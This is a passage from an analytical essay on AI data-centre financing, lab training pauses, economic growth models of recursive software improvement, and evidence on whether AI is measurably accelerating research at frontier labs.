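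The financing is also far smaller than the 2028 claim requires. The Anthropic projects use about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt. In the test above, the two labs add 75 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028, which would require about $3.4 trillion of debt at the same rate, nearly 70 times the projects' total. Broadcom and its financial partners have designed their scheme to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, little more than a quarter of the 75 gigawatts.

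Lenders became much more cautious two months after the study. In the autumn, Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reported that more than 30 people involved in data-centre deals all found it significantly harder to raise money than a few months before. At least 18 data-centre financings carried yields above 10%. A large European bank was close to the most it could lend to the sector, and some insurers had reached their limits.

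Higher interest rates alone wouldn't stop the labs. If a lab borrows $50 million per megawatt, each additional percentage point adds $0.5 million per megawatt to its yearly costs. That is small compared with the usual rent, so the lab can afford several points more. The more serious problem is that some lenders may refuse to lend at any reasonable rate because they already hold too much of this debt.

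Lenders also dislike contracts that let the customer leave. One hedge fund turned down a deal when it found that the customer could back out if the project was more than three months late. These concerns grew after Oracle warned that it might defer payments on a huge New Mexico data centre if the project ran late. Labs want the right to leave because they don't know how much compute they will need, but it makes data centres harder to finance.

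Debt has become more expensive for some borrowers than for others. Reuters analysed 110 bonds to measure the extra interest investors demanded over safe benchmarks, and CNA published the analysis as *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The table shows how much this extra interest rose in the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Median rise, in percentage points |
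|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |

Even CoreWeave could still borrow. Its unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5%, but it expected to pay 7 to 7.5% on its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips. Borrowing costs also depended on a data centre's tenant. The extra interest on bonds for a data centre leased to Amazon rose by 0.61 points, compared with 2.90 points for one leased to CoreWeave.

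OpenAI is probably more exposed to this than Anthropic, since it gets much of its compute from Oracle and CoreWeave. Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns* reports that Oracle plans to raise only $20 billion of additional capital over the next several years. That would pay for 0.4 gigawatts, so Oracle will need its own cash, or its customers' and suppliers' money, to build more.

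One weakness of Anthropic's arrangement is that a guarantee from Broadcom is worth less to lenders when they are worried about Broadcom. At the end of October, insuring Broadcom's debt against default cost a record 1.75% a year, partly because of how much the company had promised on Anthropic's behalf. Broadcom was still putting together a $63 billion package for Anthropic's chips, almost twice the size of the earlier one. It planned to sell up to $21 billion of this as bonds early in 2027, and that sale will test Epoch AI's conclusion better than anything in the original study.

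So far, Epoch AI's conclusion has held up for Anthropic, which has also raised over $100 billion from shareholders since the study. It looks weaker for the build-out as a whole. If credit stays tight, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are best able to keep building, and the labs would depend more on how much compute these four are willing to rent out.

### Pauses and withheld models

Dylan Patel's main doubt about his own forecast concerns labs pausing training and holding back models, rather than chips or money. By August 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and had not yet released its Astra model, and Anthropic was holding back what he believed was the next version of Mythos. He says this is already slowing the American labs.

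A two-week training pause has little direct effect on the build-out. It lasts about 4% of a year, and the lab keeps paying for its chips and can use some of them to serve customers in the meantime. Withholding a model has a larger effect, because it leaves the lab less able to bid for compute.

If new models double a lab's revenue per megawatt every year, releasing each one six months late lowers that revenue at any moment by 29%. The most the lab can pay for compute falls by the same percentage. The lab also loses most of its lead over open models, which was six to seven months in one comparison, so the real loss could be larger.

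Patel thinks the lowest rent that could win the two labs 70% of the world's compute in 2028 is $25 million per megawatt. Even at that rent, Anthropic would have to roughly double or triple its revenue per megawatt from its level in the first half of 2026. Older contracts at lower rents would make this easier, but a lab can't easily raise its revenue that much with models it isn't selling.

Release delays of a few weeks or months don't rule this out. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers in September, not long after the interview. Dwarkesh Patel thinks that if labs can keep releasing their models, revenue will rise well above $100 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, so a lab could lose part of that growth and still outbid most others for compute. The forecast is less likely to hold if governments or the labs themselves routinely keep the best models from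 customers.

Rules about data centres and rules about models would affect concentration differently. A state that blocks new data centres makes compute scarcer, which hurts weaker bidders most and may increase the leading labs' share of a smaller total. A rule that delays only the most capable models reduces the revenue of those labs in particular. Patel notes that the regulation the labs have called for slows them more than it slows Chinese developers of open models.

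## When reinvestment would become an intelligence explosion

The supply of chips, buildings and loans limits how fast the labs can turn revenue into compute. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion are thinking of a faster route, in which AI systems improve the software that runs on chips the labs already have.

### Three loops with different speeds

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought distinguished three feedback loops by whether AI systems improve software, chip design or chip production.

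In the software loop, AI systems find better ways to train and run models. A lab can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and they look for the next improvement. Each cycle lasts as long as it takes to find, test and deploy an improvement. Some improvements need only a code change, but others need a new model. Pre-training Anthropic's Mythos, for example, took about two months.

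In the chip design loop, AI systems design chips that do more computation per dollar or per watt. A new design must be tested and manufactured before anyone can use it, and it doesn't improve chips that are already installed.

In the chip production loop, AI systems and the money they earn increase the number of chips that factories make. One cycle can take years because it can include building a new factory and waiting for lithography machines. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops other than the software loop may take five to 20 years, rather than a few months, to have dramatic effects.

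The compounding that Dylan Patel describes is mostly part of the production loop, but only to the extent that the labs' spending causes companies to make more chips. Renting an existing data centre such as Colossus 1 doesn't count as part of that loop.

### The growth model

Economists describe the software loop with an equation they adapted from studies of ordinary research. Let A be the level of software, defined so that doubling A halves the compute a lab needs for a given capability. Let C be research compute. Once AI systems do all the research, the research effort is A × C, because a lab can run more AI researchers if it has more chips or if each researcher needs fewer of them. Software then improves as follows:

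growth rate of A = θ(AC)^λ A^(−β)

θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort makes progress twice as fast. β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth that a given effort produces.

With C fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ exceeds β. If λ is larger by 0.2, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took eight months, infinitely many more would fit into the next four and a half years. Real software would reach some limit before then, so the equation can hold only for a while.

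If λ is smaller than β by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and progress gradually slows. More compute can prevent this. If C grows at a rate n, software growth settles at the rate where the extra effort just makes up for the harder ideas:

settled growth rate of A = λn/(β − λ)

This growth can be extremely fast without being explosive. The table gives yearly growth factors for three values of λ/β. The last column shows the number of AI workers of a fixed ability that the lab could run, which grows with A × C.

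| λ/β | Software, if compute grows ×3 | Software, if compute grows ×4 | AI workers, if compute grows ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×3 | ×4 | ×16 |
| 0.7 | ×13 | ×25 | ×102 |
| 0.8 | ×81 | ×256 | ×1,024 |

Dwarkesh Patel guessed that recursive self-improvement might increase a lab's AI workforce a hundredfold or a thousandfold a year. In this model, both rates are possible with λ below β. The growth rate would rise for a time after AI systems took over the research, then level off, and it would fade if compute stopped growing. A period of acceleration therefore doesn't prove that the software loop can keep accelerating by itself.

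*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses different terms for these outcomes. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI systems being enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and compute, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It also separates both from automation, since AI systems could do all of a lab's research and still make slower and slower progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

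Some arguments for very rapid change don't need λ to exceed β. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the world's research effort grows less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. If AI systems can replace researchers, total research effort will start growing at roughly the AI rate. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. That would be an enormous change even if growth then settled at a constant rate.

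### What a larger share of compute adds

A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year has a settled rate of software growth about 26% higher than one whose compute grows threefold (ln 4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.26), whatever the values of λ and β. If λ is half of β, for example, the first lab's software improves fourfold a year and the second lab's threefold.

The advantage lasts only while the lab's compute grows faster than everyone else's. A lab that goes from 20% of the world's compute to all of it gains a one-time factor of five. If λ is below β, that gain eventually puts its software about 1.7 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, because compute growing at the world's pace, by a factor of 2.6 a year, takes that long to grow fivefold.

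Even that may be too generous. The other labs were also using their compute for research, and leading labs can learn from what others publish. A lab that takes over all the compute loses that outside research, although it also avoids some duplicated work.

A compute advantage also changes the timing when progress accelerates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a lab's progress from an AI system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses top human scientists in every domain. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the first half of the progress takes 15 of those months. Compute doubles every six months, and AI systems near the end are ten times as productive at research as those at the start.

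In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. Halving the share of compute that goes to research therefore delays the finish by only about four months, from 18 to 22. By the same formula, a lab with five times as much compute throughout would finish in a little over 10 months, almost eight months earlier. That lead would matter a great deal if the last three months brought half of the progress. But Gan assumes these parameters and takes the 18 months from another group's scenario, so we can't use the model to judge whether such an acceleration is likely.

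### When better software brings in more compute

So far C has been fixed or has grown at a rate that software doesn't affect. But a lab with better software can earn more, attract more investment and rent more chips. Suppose its research compute rises as A^η, so that η measures how strongly better software brings in compute. Research effort then rises as A^(1+η), and growth accelerates if:

λ(1 + η) > β

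If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, the software loop cannot accelerate on fixed chips. It can accelerate if η exceeds 0.25, which means each doubling of the software level brings in at least 19% more compute.

This is the strongest form of the argument that reinvestment leads to an intelligence explosion. Neither the software loop nor buying compute needs increasing returns on its own, because their returns combine. The argument also starts from something that already happens, since Anthropic's better models have clearly helped it pay for more compute.

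In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) generalize this condition to an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of other research leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. Automating even a little of the research in other sectors can therefore make a large difference.

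Attributing all growth in compute to better software would overestimate η. OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year over 2024 and 2025, and a common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which would make η almost 1.3. But OpenAI paid for that compute mostly with money from investors, and each dollar bought more of it because chips improved. Any growth that would have happened without faster software progress belongs in n, and a higher n raises the settled rate but doesn't cause it to keep rising.

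A lab can also have a high η for a while by taking compute from others. For AI companies as a whole, η depends on how much extra hardware their suppliers make when demand rises, not on how much more the companies spend.

Delays weaken the loop further. Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 1 and η is 0.3, which is enough for acceleration. If compute arrived immediately, growth would become infinite in finite time. With a delay, the growth rate can still rise without limit, but in the long run it is multiplied only by ηλ/(β − λ), here 1.2, over each delay. The growth rate would eventually rise by 20% every 18 months if compute takes 18 months to arrive, or every three years if suppliers need three years to expand.

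The software also has to be better at tasks customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI systems might become very good at tasks with easily checked results, such as making training code run faster, long before they get as good at messier work. The software loop could then accelerate while bringing in hardly any extra revenue or compute.

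### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

The growth model treats research effort as one quantity, but a lab uses research compute both to run AI researchers and to run their experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows while the capacity for experiments stays the same, the researchers may have to wait for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce experiments with more thinking, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers the lab has.

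The table shows how much research effort increases when the number of researchers rises and compute for experiments stays fixed, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×10 | ×1.8 | ×3.2 | ×4.6 |
| ×100 | ×1.98 | ×10 | ×35 |
| ×1,000 | ×2.0 | ×32 | ×330 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive how the threshold depends on σ when a lab's chips are fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight in research, so λ has to exceed twice β if labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

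They then estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies change their compute per employee by more than 10% when this relative price changes by 10%, compute and labor are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu find a response of about 26%, which gives the σ of 2.58 in the table.

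The result reverses when Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of raw compute. Experiments near the scale of the best models need more compute as those models grow, so they divide each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. This gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers has no effect unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

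The estimate for large experiments is the weaker of the two because Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research to training compute, one to three at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments per company never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful because it implies a far larger share for training than Denain and Wu's estimate of 9.6% for final training runs, although the two sources may define training differently.

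The estimate that favours substitution isn't secure either. Calculating the price of compute another way lowers σ to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar to the main one, but the main estimate is above the threshold of 1 and this one is below it, with a margin of error that includes 1. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research. The data cover only four companies, whose compute and staff mostly grew together, so they can't show whether AI researchers could replace experiments. An automated lab running millions of AI researchers would also be far outside the range of these data.

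### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three numbers, without choosing a value for σ. If the product is above 1, progress in AI capabilities can sustain its own acceleration.

One of the numbers is the return to research, which equals λ/β. Over a long period of steady progress, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of this return. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and effort to be tripling each year, so their estimate is 1.

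Another factor is how much capability a lab gains from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Doubling training compute raises the score by about 4.5 points, and they assume doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

Finally, the loop's strength depends on how much each additional ECI point increases research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is strong enough if each point makes research about 15% more productive. Doubling A would then add 4.5 points and roughly double research effort, just enough to make up for new ideas being harder to find.

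They have almost no direct evidence on this increase, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's own staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, a little over half the rate needed to reach the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold instead.

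The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the strength of the loop recalculated with other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and with either a twofold or a fourfold gain in productivity over the 16 points. All the calculations use their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Loop strength, productivity ×2 | Loop strength, productivity ×4 |
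|---|---|---|---|
| ×2.5 (pre-training at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| ×3 (pre-training) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| ×3.5 (all stages) | 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| ×10 (all stages) | 2.10 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two highest estimates passes the threshold, and that combination is probably too favourable. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A gain on tasks that people do raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research also needs experiments. If research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is also lower than the table's last row implies.

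The loop could be stronger than these figures suggest, because they average over all 16 points. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for researchers' productivity, while later steps helped much more. If most of the gain came with the latest models, each new point is now worth more than 9%.

The λ/β column shows what might happen if AI systems took over all software research and doubling A doubled the research effort. The estimates lie on both sides of 1. Earlier research is also inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies of software find returns too low for an intelligence explosion without additional feedback loops. Whitfill and Wu read a 2024 survey of such evidence as mixed, with λ possibly above β.

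Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating AI's contribution to research from what labs pay for it. If a lab spends efficiently, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI researchers shows how much they contribute at the margin. Multiplying this share by an estimate of how much each ECI point improves an AI researcher's work gives the increase in research effort per point.

Older studies imply that each point is worth 15 to 30% more AI researchers. At the high estimate, a lab would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At the low estimate, even the entire budget would fall just short. No lab publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think labs still spend little on running AI researchers compared with staff and experiments. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for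 internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so this spending may not stay low.

These calculations leave out the money that better models bring in. Cunningham and colleagues have a fuller condition that includes this money, but they haven't yet estimated that condition, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. By their formula, buying training compute could sustain acceleration on its own if each ECI point raised the compute budget by about 15%.

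Anthropic seems to pass this test. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 20 times its quarterly average in the first half of 2025, which is roughly 20% growth per ECI point, compounded over 16 points. But some of the revenue came from customers who took time to adopt AI, or from extra capacity to serve them, rather than from better models. The formula also assumes that compute grows one-for-one with the money available. That may be reasonable for one lab that can outbid others, but it fails when all the labs compete for a limited supply of chips.

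### The dispute over compute

People disagree about whether compute will hold back the software loop, and therefore about what a larger share of compute is worth. If progress needs many large experiments, the labs with the most chips have a lasting advantage, but an explosion has to wait for chip factories to make more chips. If AI researchers can get by with few experiments, an explosion is possible on existing chips, and a lab with much less compute than OpenAI might start one. Evidence that progress depends on large experiments would therefore make outbidding other labs for compute more valuable and a software explosion less likely.

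One argument for the bottleneck is that much of past algorithmic progress helps large training runs more than small ones, according to research by Gundlach and colleagues that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. In an extreme case, a better algorithm is useless without more compute. Suppose capability equals training compute times the smaller of two numbers, the software level and training compute. With training compute at 10, raising the software level from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but after that only more chips would raise capability further.

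But researchers may have found such algorithms because they were looking for them. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to develop methods for a fixed amount. If AI systems had to work with fixed compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Whitfill and Wu also point out that better researchers could learn more from small experiments. Nobody knows how far either kind of improvement could go.

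A newer argument comes from METR's tests, in which AI agents try to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. The agents find some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stops after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers continues to bring gains. One explanation is that the agents can find only the easy improvements. These results are evidence against an explosion from simply running more copies of current agents, but they are much weaker evidence about future models, which might find improvements that current ones can't.

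AI systems may also be good at only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on a process that AI systems can improve and half on one they can't. Even if they eliminate all the compute used by the first process, the run will still need half as much as before. Similarly, code that already uses chips at 50% of their potential can become at most twice as fast. Either limit would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

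Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI systems take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The dispute then depends on how quickly AI can automate research, including the parts that require judgement. There is some evidence of progress on those parts. In an assessment by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing between options is easier than running a whole research programme.

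Limits on parallel work, as well as on compute, could hold back a large population of AI researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual growth models wrongly let any number of researchers work at once. If two teams make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing. Some work also has to happen in order, because one experiment depends on the result of another. More chips let a lab run more experiments at the same time, but they don't shorten a sequence of dependent experiments.

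Trammell also models the ability to divide research among many workers and combine their results. If this ability improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual threshold still applies. If it improves faster than software but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

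Unlike people, AI researchers can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when they replace human teams. They could also speed up research without growing in number if they became more capable individually or more varied in how they think. Their biases are now strongly correlated, so a thousand copies of one model may explore fewer ideas than a much smaller group of people.

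In a broader review of economic research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. They are more confident that machines able to produce everything, including more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. That result concerns the production loop, so it depends on factories and power plants as well as software.

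Trammell proposes measuring the limit on parallel research by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, and the same amount of time to work on it. Experimenters could then see how many agents it takes before extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Fixing the time separates the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as research advances.

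## Whether AI progress is accelerating as an explosion requires

AI progress would be evidence of an intelligence explosion only if its growth rate kept rising, and by more than growth in compute explains. Suppose the length of tasks that AI systems can finish quadruples every year. After five years the tasks are about 1,000 times as long, but the growth rate hasn't changed, so this isn't an explosion. A single increase in the growth rate, from doubling to quadrupling every year, isn't one either, since a new training method could cause it. The yearly factor would have to keep rising, say from four to six to ten, and we would still have to check whether the labs' additional chips explained the rise.

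### Scores on capability tests

Epoch AI scales the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain accompanied roughly a doubling of the task length that METR measures. A steady rise in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

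Progress on the index sped up in 2024. In one analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Its newer analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to earlier kinds of model. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and the line for earlier models rises 6.

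Since then, the rate has gone up and down without a clear direction.

| Best models compared | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 11.7 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 4.3 | 12 |

The long-run trend was a better guide to AI progress than the apparent acceleration in the winter of 2025–26 or the apparent slowdown the following summer. Epoch AI fitted its trend line for reasoning models to 13 models, the latest from June 2026. For early September, the line gives a score of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI.

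The scores are also consistent with gentle acceleration. A curve fitted to the same 13 models has a slope, in points per year, that increases by about 2.6 each year, with a standard error of 2.5. It predicts a score of 166.5 for Astra, which is about as accurate as the line's prediction. By the end of 2027 the two predictions will be about seven points apart, and that should be enough to tell which is right.

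Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares such shapes more systematically. It tests eight, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each shape to only the earlier models, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. On the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of maths tests, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning line starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

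A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover maths and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

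The timing also counts against AI's help with research as the cause of the 2024 speed-up, since even in early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive. Epoch AI points instead to labs using more reinforcement learning, devoting more compute to running models, and training models to write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

### Task lengths and real work

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than the ECI because its unit is hours of human work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 3.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months later. METR could say only that Claude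 Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, it needs enough tasks that are too long for the model, and it has few of those left for the best models. The estimates also depend on the statistical method, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent ones by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The shorter doubling time is evidence of acceleration, but an explosion requires it to keep shrinking, and the estimates became unreliable before anyone could see whether it would. Models may also handle longer tasks partly because developers spend more compute on each attempt.

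Tests based on paid work avoid some of these problems. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI system's work on freelance projects with that of a paid professional. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. When the index came out, the best system did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

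It is hard to get a growth rate from these numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, about half as much as Fable 5, but Anthropic released it only 12 days before Fable 5, so the gap between them is little evidence of the pace of progress. The newer models also used better agent software than the earlier ones. A high ECI score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of an employee.

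### How much research AI does inside the labs

The steepest increases appear in the labs' own data. Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures depend partly on Claude's judgement of itself.

This share grew at least 26-fold in six months, to 26%, but it can't quadruple from here because it would pass 100%. Its growth also greatly overstates its effect on the pace of research. If the 26% refers to working time, Claude does its part instantly, and people spend all the time they save on the rest, research goes 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Under the same assumptions, research would go twice as fast if Claude led half of the work and ten times as fast if it led 90%. Automating the last few tasks would therefore speed up research far more than automating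 the first quarter did.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 worth of coding agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using over $7,000 worth. Tunguz puts the median in late March at $14, which implies a doubling time of less than a month. Epoch AI also found that usage had recently been doubling about once a month.

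If that continued for another year, the median researcher would use about $2.5 million worth of agents a day, so growth has to slow. Growth was also uneven before August. Willison notes that the median stayed at around $150 to $165 from June into July, then rose sharply in late July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase could be due to the model's higher price.

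### Why heavier use doesn't show faster research

Spending on agents measures what goes into research, so it would grow just as fast if most of the agents' running time were wasted. OpenAI's agents ran for a combined 3.1 working days for every day its researchers worked, but an agent may take eight hours to do what a person could do in one. Adoption figures have the same weakness. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports that about 98% of staff use OpenAI's coding agent, up from roughly 40% a year or so earlier, but these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the agent.

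Even when agents save time on part of a project, the rest may take as long as before. A project might require four weeks of programming, four weeks of waiting for experiments and two weeks of deciding what to do next. If agents make the programming ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks instead of ten. The researcher might use 40 times as much AI as before and still finish only 1.6 times as many projects.

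OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become bottlenecks, and it says compute may also become a bigger bottleneck. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning so far. The agents have succeeded more often at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of those successes.

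Some of OpenAI's other figures are closer to measuring output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. But OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute, so researchers could have run more experiments without agents' help. A better sign of saved time is that researchers now ask each other for less technical help. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

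### The dispute over the current speed-up

OpenAI says these findings match many of its staff's impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though it doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as its usage figures. The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

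That seems to contradict OpenAI's report that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but the two claims may concern different tasks. OpenAI counts the jobs its researchers choose to give agents and uses an AI classifier to judge success. Researchers learn which jobs agents are good at, so the success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. The rate can also understate improvement if researchers start giving agents messier jobs that would take a person the same time. A fixed set of tasks avoids both problems but may leave out much of what agents now do.

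More direct evidence on the pace of research comes from METR, which estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report from denar.mk, also describes the effect as roughly twofold and says many uncertainties remain. METR's estimate of 1.9 is well below the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff had reported for themselves, as we would expect if parts of the work haven't sped up.

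A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model didn't meet its threshold, which is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR's figure was for a newer internal model, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. But Mowshowitz considers the models close enough in ability that Anthropic can't be confident in its conclusion. His doubt seems justified, since METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to 2 and its range extends to 3. Even if the model did meet the threshold, that alone wouldn't mean an explosion had begun. An explosion would require the factor to keep rising as models improved, and a single estimate can't show whether it is rising.

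Naam's scepticism and the labs' claims conflict less than they seem to. AI can speed up research somewhat before the effect shows in released models, especially when the heaviest use began only in the summer. Astra came out in September, so much of the research behind it must have been done before the summer.

### Compute, staff and AI help all grew together

Even if progress speeds up, it will be hard to tell why. Since 2023 the labs have had more chips, more researchers and better AI tools every year. If chips, staff and AI use each grow by a steady factor, they all form straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The ECI also rises in a straight line, by 14 points a year. We could credit all 14 points to compute, or nine to compute, two to staff and three to AI tools, and either account would fit the scores as well as the other.

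We can try to subtract the effect of training compute, using the previous section's estimate that each doubling adds about 4.5 points. The last column shows how much algorithms would have to improve each year to account for the rest.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Points from compute | Points left out of 14 | Implied yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×3 | 7.1 | 6.9 | ×2.9 |
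| ×4.1 | 9.2 | 4.8 | ×2.1 |
| ×5 | 10.4 | 3.6 | ×1.7 |

None of these remainders requires algorithms to improve faster than the 2.8 to 3 times a year that researchers commonly estimate. On this calculation, compute growth and ordinary algorithmic progress are enough to explain the recent trend.

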